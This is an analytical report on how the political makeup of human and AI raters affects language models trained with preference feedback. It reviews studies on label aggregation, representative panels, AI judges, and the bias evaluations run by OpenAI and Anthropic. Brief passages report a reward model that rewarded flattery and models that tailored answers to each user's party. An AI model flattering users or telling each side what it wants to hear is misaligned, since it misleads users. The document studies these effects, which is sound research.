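Only 208 participants were on the conservative side of the scale, so the model trained on their ratings learned from at most 1,040 judgments of emotional awareness. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and all were "uncensored" versions with few safety restrictions. A commercial chatbot that already handles such prompts politely would probably change less.

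### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested how the treatment of disagreement affects the model by training on five versions of the toxicity ratings. The label counts in the table are calculated from the study's totals.

| Labels used for training | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
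| Majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. The paper doesn't report using training sets of equal size, and the full set has about three times as many labels as the majority set. The poor result for unanimous ratings could easily come from having so little data.

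Majority vote probably did badly more because each answer had few raters than because the dataset was smaller. Averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. (The two methods could still produce different numbers of usable comparisons, because DPO needs one answer to score above another.) Each answer had only about three raters, who chose among five options. They must often have picked three different ones, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why majority vote barely beat a single rater. A developer with ten raters per answer would presumably lose less by taking the majority.

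The result supports averaging the labels or keeping all of them, but it provides little evidence about protecting a political minority, since raters' politics didn't predict their toxicity ratings in this study.

### Experiments that vary only the mix of feedback

Liberals and conservatives also differ in age, religion and much else, and the two groups in this study rated partly different answers. Simulated raters avoid both problems. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) started with identical copies of a model and gave them the same survey questions and candidate answers. One copy learned from feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other from the reverse. The researchers generated the feedback from Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew surveys.

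They then tested the copies on 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five training runs per model. Some of the divergence may be random, and the researchers didn't train two copies on the same mix to measure how much. But in all 15 runs, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback chose the more Democratic answers on average, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

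The effect can also extend to topics that the feedback never covered. When Törnberg and colleagues removed a whole area from training, such as economic policy, the two Qwen copies still gave different answers to about 40% of the questions in that area. The other two models showed this less consistently. A lopsided panel may therefore affect a model's answers about immigration even if it never rated any on that topic.

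These numbers come from a stress test and aren't estimates for real chatbots. Few panels are split 90/10, and the researchers chose strong training settings to make the effect visible. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions, so the strength of the training may matter as much as the makeup of the panel.

A smaller test by the same team comes closest to measuring the effect of balancing raters. The researchers replaced progressively more of each copy's one-sided feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The share of questions on which the copies differed fell from 31.9% to 16.9% when half the feedback was shared, and to 3.8% when all of it was. The test used a very small model and one run per condition, but the drop is expected, since copies that receive the same feedback should end up alike. Both copies could still lean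 the same way. Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling feedback doesn't settle whose preferences should define the shared target.

Feedback from a chatbot's users may be politically lopsided even if the paid panel isn't. In an earlier experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. A developer that balances its hired raters but also trains on thumbs-up clicks could bring the imbalance back.

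### A representative panel of real people

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested how using representative raters affects a model. From an existing dataset in which 1,394 people had rated chatbot answers, they drew by lottery a panel of 145 raters who matched US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They trained one model on the panel's feedback and another on everyone's. GPT-5.2 then judged which model's answers better fit the public's principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project.

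The panel's model won 61.8% of the comparisons, but a third model casts doubt on whether the panel's representativeness explains that result. Sana and colleagues trained the third model on all 1,394 raters, giving more weight to those whom the lottery was more likely to pick. They prove that this weighting has the same training objective as the lottery does on average. If representativeness explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have done about as well, but it won only 52.0% of its comparisons with the unweighted model.

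Something else probably accounts for much of the difference. The panel supplied a tenth as much data, so its model was trained on each comparison about ten times as often. The researchers checked whether the panel's model led because training had changed it more, and it stayed ahead when they shortened its training. But they drew only one panel, which may have happened to contain good raters. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on ratings from 145 people picked at random, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

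The study can't show how political balance among raters affects the trained model, because politics wasn't one of the seven traits. The panel also had few Americans, since only 56 of its members were in the US part of the dataset.

### Equal feedback with unequal results

Equal amounts of feedback from each side may not move a model equally far. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of each of four models, one to give the answers most common among Democrats and the other to give those most common among Republicans. Each version learned from 28,170 preference pairs on the same questions. Before training, the models already matched Democrats' answers more often than Republicans'. Training roughly doubled that gap. The Democratic version of each model improved more than the Republican version.

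This result is a problem for the idea that 50% of the raters should have 50% of the influence. The experiment used separate models trained on each side's labels, so we don't know whether the same thing happens when one model is trained on both. Developers should check the finished model instead of assuming that equal numbers of raters were enough.

### Political lean from other sources

In the PARETO study, most chatbots' ordinary answers got more approval from liberals. Left-leaning raters could explain this, but developers don't publish their raters' politics, and a model can acquire a political lean in several other ways.

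An influential early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023), compared models' answers with US opinion surveys. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) summarizes the study as finding that base models, which have only learned to predict text, tended to lean right, and that later training (fine-tuning) moved them left.

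Later work also found a leftward shift, but from a different starting point. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, compared base models with chatbots on four measures, including their policy recommendations and their tone about politicians. Base models leaned slightly left on three measures and were near the center on the other. Chatbots leaned further left. Rozado cautions that base models often answer incoherently, which makes any lean hard to measure. The comparison also can't isolate the raters' effect, because chatbot training includes example answers and written rules as well as ratings.

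**Pretraining data.** *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sorted documents from the training sets of three open model families by political leaning. The political skew of the documents correlated strongly with the positions of most of the base models. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarizes the skew as left-leaning. A correlation across a few models doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' lean, but no rater was involved in pretraining.

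Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide better causal evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, though not about left-right politics. They trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on identical preference data. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, an existing Llama-based reward model favored "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one favored "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

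More feedback narrowed the difference, but it became small only after roughly 100,000 preferences. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much training. If political leanings persist in the same way, a small balanced panel of raters would be unlikely to remove them.

Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia, after removing the few items with political content. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 cases, and the gap was usually bigger in larger models.

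The lean was strong on labor unions but reversed on the death penalty and taxes. The researchers found little sign that writing style explained most of it, and they left the cause open. Some of the left-leaning statements, such as those on climate change, may have been more accurate. GPT-3.5 wrote all of the statements, so the pairs may also have been uneven in quality. A developer could see a left lean even if its raters only checked facts and did so correctly.

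**Example answers.** Before collecting preferences, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that this stage generally sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them much. Törnberg and colleagues did produce large shifts, but with feedback that was much more one-sided than ordinary preference data. A developer that balances its raters should also look at who writes its example answers.

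The political content of training data doesn't always have a visible effect. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular political quiz, but political content in the fine-tuning data made no distinct difference. The quiz could have missed a real shift, because it has few questions and the scores also changed with the wording of the prompt.

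**Guidelines.** One-sided instructions can bias a balanced panel's ratings, as the "illegal alien" example showed. Even good instructions don't guarantee the intended result. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that an AI model gave while following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The reward model still rewarded flattery, even though the principles discourage it. A rule against political favoritism could fail in the same way.

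Ali and colleagues trained models on the same ratings with DPO and with GRPO, a method that compares several of the model's own answers and reinforces the better ones. DPO raised emotional awareness by 8.4 points and GRPO by 2.9. That 5.5-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between using liberal and conservative feedback.

### What a balanced panel can correct

Balancing the panel can remove a lean caused by having too many raters on one side, but the benefit may be modest. If the 4.9-point difference in emotional awareness changes in proportion to the panel's makeup, moving from a 70/30 panel to a 50/50 panel would change the score by about one point. The change could be much larger on a topic that splits the parties and with stronger training.

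A balanced panel won't necessarily remove a lean the model already had. Under Rafailov and colleagues' formula, the model's starting odds change only if the panel's labels create a reward gap between the two answers. Suppose a model starts by giving the left's preferred answer to the voter-ID question 80% of the time, and a balanced panel splits evenly between the two answers. The reward gap is then zero, so the model still gives the left's answer 80% of the time.

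To bring the model to 50%, the panel would have to prefer the other answer. Support for the left's answer would need to be about 47% if β (the strength of the drift penalty) is 0.1, and 20% if β is 1. Developers should not pick raters to hit such a number, because it would differ for every question. A better approach is to add a third answer that both sides like more than either of the first two. A balanced panel would then pull the model toward that answer from any starting point.

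Political balance also doesn't correct errors that both sides share or make careless raters more careful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A shift that large could outweigh the benefit of a better political mix.

A balanced panel can teach a model to tell each side what it wants to hear. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with each example stating the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen almost never did. Developers could discourage this tailoring by hiding the user's party from the model during training, or by having raters from both sides judge the answers given to each party's supporters.

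### An experiment to isolate the panel's effect

None of these studies varies the politics of real raters while holding everything else fixed. A developer could do so as follows:

1. Choose one model that hasn't yet had preference training, and write two answers to each of 3,000 prompts. Include neutral and angry wording, since Stray and colleagues found lower approval for answers to charged prompts.
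2. Have ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning raters label every item under the same guidelines. Recruit sides that are similar in age, gender and education.
3. Build training sets with ten labels per item, drawn in different political proportions. Every set then has the same items and the same number of labels.
4. Build two balanced sets from entirely different raters, to see how much models differ when the political mix is the same.
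5. Train a model on each set with identical settings, and repeat each run several times.
6. Have new raters from both sides judge the models' answers to new prompts without knowing which model wrote them. Check the answers' accuracy separately.

The table shows invented results. Lean is the left's approval minus the right's, in percentage points.

| Model | Lean |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | +8 |
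| Panel 70% left | +13 |
| Balanced panel, first group of raters | +7 |
| Balanced panel, second group of raters | +9 |
| Panel 70% right | +3 |

Here, balancing a panel that was 70% left-leaning reduces the model's lean by about five points. The two balanced models differ by only two points, so the improvement is probably not due to chance, though the repeated runs would need to confirm this. The remaining eight points existed before any rater took part, so the developer should look for their cause in the pretraining data or the example answers.

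Repeating the experiment with a second base model and a second set of guidelines would show which of these choices matters most. The first version needs 60,000 labels, which would cost $60,000 at the $1 per rating that Resnick and colleagues paid. A large developer can easily afford that. A developer that already records its raters' politics and collects several labels per item from each side could run a smaller version with its existing data.

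## Using AI judges in place of human panels

Human panels are too slow for some jobs. If three experts each spent ten minutes on every one of 12,542 chatbot answers, they would all be working full-time for about a year. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Many organizations therefore have people rate a limited number of answers, use those ratings to calibrate an AI judge, and let the judge rate the rest. RAND describes the cost and slowness of expert grading as the main obstacle to evaluating models at scale, but warns that AI judges can be biased, can be easily thrown off, and can disagree with experts.

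### From expert criteria to an AI judge

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots on politics and other sensitive subjects, describes a fairly typical procedure in Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*:

1. Staff collect political topics and questions from online sources.
2. Experts explain in long interviews what a good answer looks like, and staff turn their explanations into written criteria.
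3. The experts apply the criteria to real chatbot answers. Where they reach different conclusions, staff revise the criteria and the experts try again.
4. Staff give the AI judges the criteria, the experts' scores and the reasoning behind them.
5. Staff compare the judges' scores with the experts' and adjust the judges until the two match closely.
6. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel of experts and to the company's leadership.

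The third step works well when the experts disagree because a criterion is vague. But when left-leaning and right-leaning experts disagree because their values differ, staff could reach agreement by quietly dropping the question that divides them. Forum AI accepts that some disagreement will remain, and says it aims for its judges to match the "central tendency" of expert opinion.

Escalating hard cases to a human panel depends on someone or something noticing that they are hard. If an AI judge confidently passes a slanted answer, nobody sends it to the panel. A developer should therefore also send the panel a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts, along with any answer on which judges built from different companies' models disagree.

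### Forum AI's experts and NewsBench

Campbell Brown, a former news anchor who later ran Meta's news partnerships, co-founded Forum AI. Its network has more than 500 experts, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI*. They include Larry Summers, a former Democratic Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican Speaker of the House.

A panel that includes former officials such as Summers and McCarthy is better suited to a developer who wants accuracy than to one who wants representation. Former officials know how budget negotiations work, but Summers and McCarthy may agree with each other about trade or foreign policy more than either agrees with many of his own party's voters.

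For NewsBench, launched in 2026, Forum AI gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 prompts about news, politics and consumer topics. *Introducing NewsBench* calls the 12,542 answers "expert-judged", but AI judges scored them against a standard set by experts. The AI judges found a factual error in about 30% of answers and failed almost a quarter on neutrality.

The announcement opens with the more alarming claim that an answer about the midterm elections has a 90% chance of containing a factual error, a clear partisan lean, a citation to foreign state-controlled media, or some combination. Across all topics, these faults appeared in about 30%, 25% and 15% of answers, so they would affect at most about 70% of answers, even if no answer had more than one. Either the midterm answers were much worse than average, or the 90% includes other faults.

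Forum AI adjusted its judges until they reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. The announcement refers readers to a white paper for the method and doesn't explain the calculation. To interpret the figure, a developer would need to know:

- Whether the judges were tested on new answers. If staff used the same answers to adjust the judges and to test them, 86% is probably too high.
- How often the experts agreed with one another. If two experts agree 86% of the time, the judges are doing about as well as a person could.
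- What happened to answers on which the experts reached no consensus. Leaving them out would raise the score and remove the most political items.

The figure also needs a baseline. If a quarter of answers fail on neutrality, a judge that passed every answer would be right 75% of the time.

Forum AI argues that AI companies can't objectively grade their own work, and that their internal teams bring their own political leanings to the task. This is a good argument for outside evaluation, but Forum AI has interests of its own. Axios reports that it charges AI companies a monthly fee for evaluations and offers them training data. It therefore has a reason to find faults that its data could fix. Some of its experts are paid, others own equity, and its investors include the venture fund of the AI company Perplexity.

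According to *Forum AI Scales Elite Experts for LLM Evaluation*, the company also offers its judges for reward modeling, so a developer could train a model to score well with these judges. A higher NewsBench score would then be weak evidence that the model had become fairer.

### Ad Fontes Media's rating model

Ad Fontes Media trains a model directly on its panels' scores. Otero and colleagues write that the company announced the model in August 2023, when it had more than 70,000 human-rated articles and episodes as training data. The model now rates about 150,000 articles a day, more than the human panels have rated in seven years.

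On average, the AI judge's scores differ from the analysts' scores by about four points for both bias and reliability. Otero and colleagues consider this quite accurate because the standard deviation between human analysts is about three points. But the four-point figure is an average distance from a panel's combined score, while the three-point figure measures how much individual analysts vary around their own average.

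A fairer comparison is how far an extra analyst would typically be from the average of the original three. If analysts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three, this is

0.80 × 3 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 2.8 points

where 0.80 converts a standard deviation into an average distance. The model's typical error is therefore about 45% larger than an extra analyst's. The true difference may be smaller, since the analysts can revise their scores after discussion, which makes them look more alike.

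Every day, the company runs newly human-rated articles through the model and compares the scores. This is a good practice because it can reveal when the model has fallen behind a change in politics. But an average distance ignores the direction of the errors. An average of four points could come from scattered errors that cancel out, or from a model that places every article four points too far left. If the company published the average error with its direction, separately for left, center and right outlets, readers could tell which is the case.

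The model only rates articles from outlets that people have already rated, so it would also help to compare it with a much simpler method that gives each new article its outlet's average score. If that method were also off by about four points, the model would have learned little beyond the outlets' reputations.

### How high agreement can hide a political error

Suppose a balanced panel and an AI judge both classify 1,000 answers as neutral, left-slanting or right-slanting, with these invented results:

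| Panel's verdict | Answers | Judge agrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Left-slanting | 150 | 54 | 36% |
| Right-slanting | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

The judge agrees with the panel 86% of the time but labels most of the left-slanting answers neutral. If it also wrongly labels 14 neutral answers as slanted, seven in each direction, it reports 61 left-slanting answers and 127 right-slanting ones. The model being judged then appears to slant right about twice as often as left, although the panel found no difference. A developer that trained on these verdicts would penalize right-wing slant much more often than left-wing slant.

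If left and right raters agree on most items, an AI judge can match the panel well overall while siding with the left on nearly every item that splits the panel. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for those items, and compare the judge with each side as well as with the combined verdict.

A random sample of human ratings can also correct the judge's overall figures. Suppose the judge flags 10% of all answers as left-slanting. In the sample, it flags 9% while the human panel flags 15%. Adding the six-point difference to the judge's 10% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. This corrects the overall figure but not the individual labels, so it is more useful for testing a model than for training one.

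### OpenAI's and Anthropic's automated tests

For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each running from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and charged. One of its models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
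- expressing political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-5 thinking, against reference answers the company had written to illustrate its own standard. OpenAI doesn't mention any check by human raters whose politics were known. GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models tested, so its good score may partly reflect a preference for its own style.

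OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If the share is similar for ChatGPT, OpenAI's estimate implies bias in fewer than one political response in 500. That is still far below NewsBench's failure rate of almost a quarter, so the two tests must differ greatly in their prompts or in what they count as a failure. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the public probably perceives more bias than their test finds, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

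Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether models treat mirrored requests alike, such as requests for essays defending the Democratic and Republican approaches to healthcare. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing views, and refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

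Because a Claude model was grading Claude models, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most pairs pass. If each grader passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). With that pass rate, 92% agreement is a kappa of about 0.56, which is moderate.

The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval* explains that Claude's cut-off for opposing views was changed to match GPT-5 before the two were compared. Some of their agreement on that measure therefore comes from this adjustment.

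Neither check can detect a political lean that the two AI graders share. Anthropic mentions that human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation, and concludes that the AI graders were more consistent. It doesn't report the human graders' politics. If some of their disagreement was between left and right, the AI graders' greater consistency would be a drawback, because they would settle a real dispute in the same direction every time.

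Anthropic has continued to report results in 2026:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| April | Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 scored 95% |
| July | Opus 5 was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, and acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of cases on claude.ai, up from 59.5% |
| September | Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 |
| October | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each scored 99% |

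The April scores come from *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*. The July and September results come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The October figure comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run site. According to the article, the Anthropic pages it drew on didn't name the grader or give the number of pairs.

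These scores don't form a reliable trend, because Anthropic updates the evaluation between releases. The test also can't show much further improvement when every new model scores 99%. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable series for its 2026 models.

### Why the tests disagree about the same chatbot

The table compares Anthropic's 2025 test with NewsBench and with PARETO, in which Americans whose political views were known rated chatbots' answers. The model versions differ between the tests.

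| Chatbot | Anthropic: even-handed pairs | NewsBench: direction of neutrality failures | PARETO: liberal approval minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94–95% | 13 left for each 1 right | 0.06 |
| GPT / ChatGPT | 89% | 16 left for each 1 right | 0.12 |
| Gemini | 97% | 5 left for each 1 right | 0.07 |
| Grok | 96% | 4 right for each 1 left | 0.01 |

Claude looks strongly left-leaning in NewsBench and only slightly so in PARETO. Both results could be correct. NewsBench's 13-to-1 ratio counts only failed answers, so it would be the same whether Claude failed 140 times in 1,000 answers or 14. PARETO averages everyone's approval of all the answers. A gap of 0.06 is about a quarter of one step on its five-point scale.

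A modest average lean can produce a lopsided ratio of failures. Suppose the slant of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and an answer fails if it goes too far in either direction. If 13% of answers fail to the left and 1% to the right, the average answer is only 0.6 standard deviations left of neutral. Halving that shift would cut the ratio from 13:1 to less than 4:1.

The two tests also measure different judgments. NewsBench uses AI judges to apply experts' standards to answers about current events, while PARETO records how much ordinary people on each side liked answers about 20 long-running issues. A conservative may approve of a helpful answer without noticing, as an expert would, that it omits a good conservative argument. But the NewsBench judges could be politically biased.

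Anthropic's even-handedness score doesn't show whether a model leans left or right. A model could score very well by writing equally good essays for both parties and still give left-leaning answers to ordinary questions. This may help explain why Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test but its failures in NewsBench leaned right four times as often as left.

NewsBench's prompts about voter ID laws show why a single measure of lean isn't enough. One prompt stated that the laws protect democracy and another that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT agreed with each prompt's claim, so its lean would average about zero even though both answers failed. Claude and Gemini passed both.

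Another way to measure slant is to ask people directly whether they see it. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. This supports NewsBench's finding for most chatbots, especially since Democrats saw the slant too. A developer should choose the measure that fits its aim and also publish results from at least one other, because each can miss a problem that another detects.

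### Simulated partisan raters

If an AI judge can imitate a panel's verdict, it might also imitate each side separately. A developer could ask a model to judge whether a response is fair as a conservative voter would, and then as a liberal voter would. This would cost almost nothing and get around the shortage of conservative raters.

In an encouraging early study, *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and had it predict how they voted. Its predictions were close to the votes the respondents reported. But the backgrounds included party and ideology, which make an American's vote easy to guess, and it is harder to predict how a conservative will rate a paragraph about school vouchers.

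In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT imitate survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt toward various political and social groups. Its averages were close to those of real people, but its answers varied less than theirs and changed with small differences in the prompt's wording. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. A panel simulated this way would understate disagreement within each side, which would make a gap between the sides look more certain than it is.

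In their study of hate speech ratings, Giorgi and colleagues also gave language models the identities of different kinds of raters. The models' biases differed from those of the real raters. Santurkar and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a member of a group didn't remove the mismatch with that group's opinions. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that party labels biased language models even for center-left and center-right parties, whose names had no detectable effect on human raters.

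These studies used older models, and current ones may do better. But even a moderate caricature of one side could change which answer wins. In the minimum-wage example, real right-leaning raters gave answer B an approval of 0.60, and B won with an average of 0.70 when the two sides had equal weight. If simulated right-leaning raters gave B only 0.45 and everything else stayed the same, B's average would fall to 0.625, and answer C would win with 0.67.

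Adding more simulated raters doesn't help much, because copies of one model make the same errors about conservatives. A more promising approach is to give the model real people's earlier ratings, as in *Beyond Demographics*. That still requires real raters, who must provide new ratings whenever the issues change.

Before relying on simulated raters, a developer should compare them with real left-leaning and right-leaning raters on new items, topic by topic. The simulation should reproduce the spread of opinion within each side and the size and direction of each gap between the sides. The direction can change with the topic. For example, conservatives are harsher about insults to Christians, and liberals are harsher about insults to immigrants.

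Until a simulation passes that test, its safest use is to decide which answers real people should see first. The developer can send a balanced human panel the answers that the simulated sides disagree about, plus a random sample of the rest. If the simulation is wrong, the panel wastes some time on easy items, but people still supply the labels used for training.
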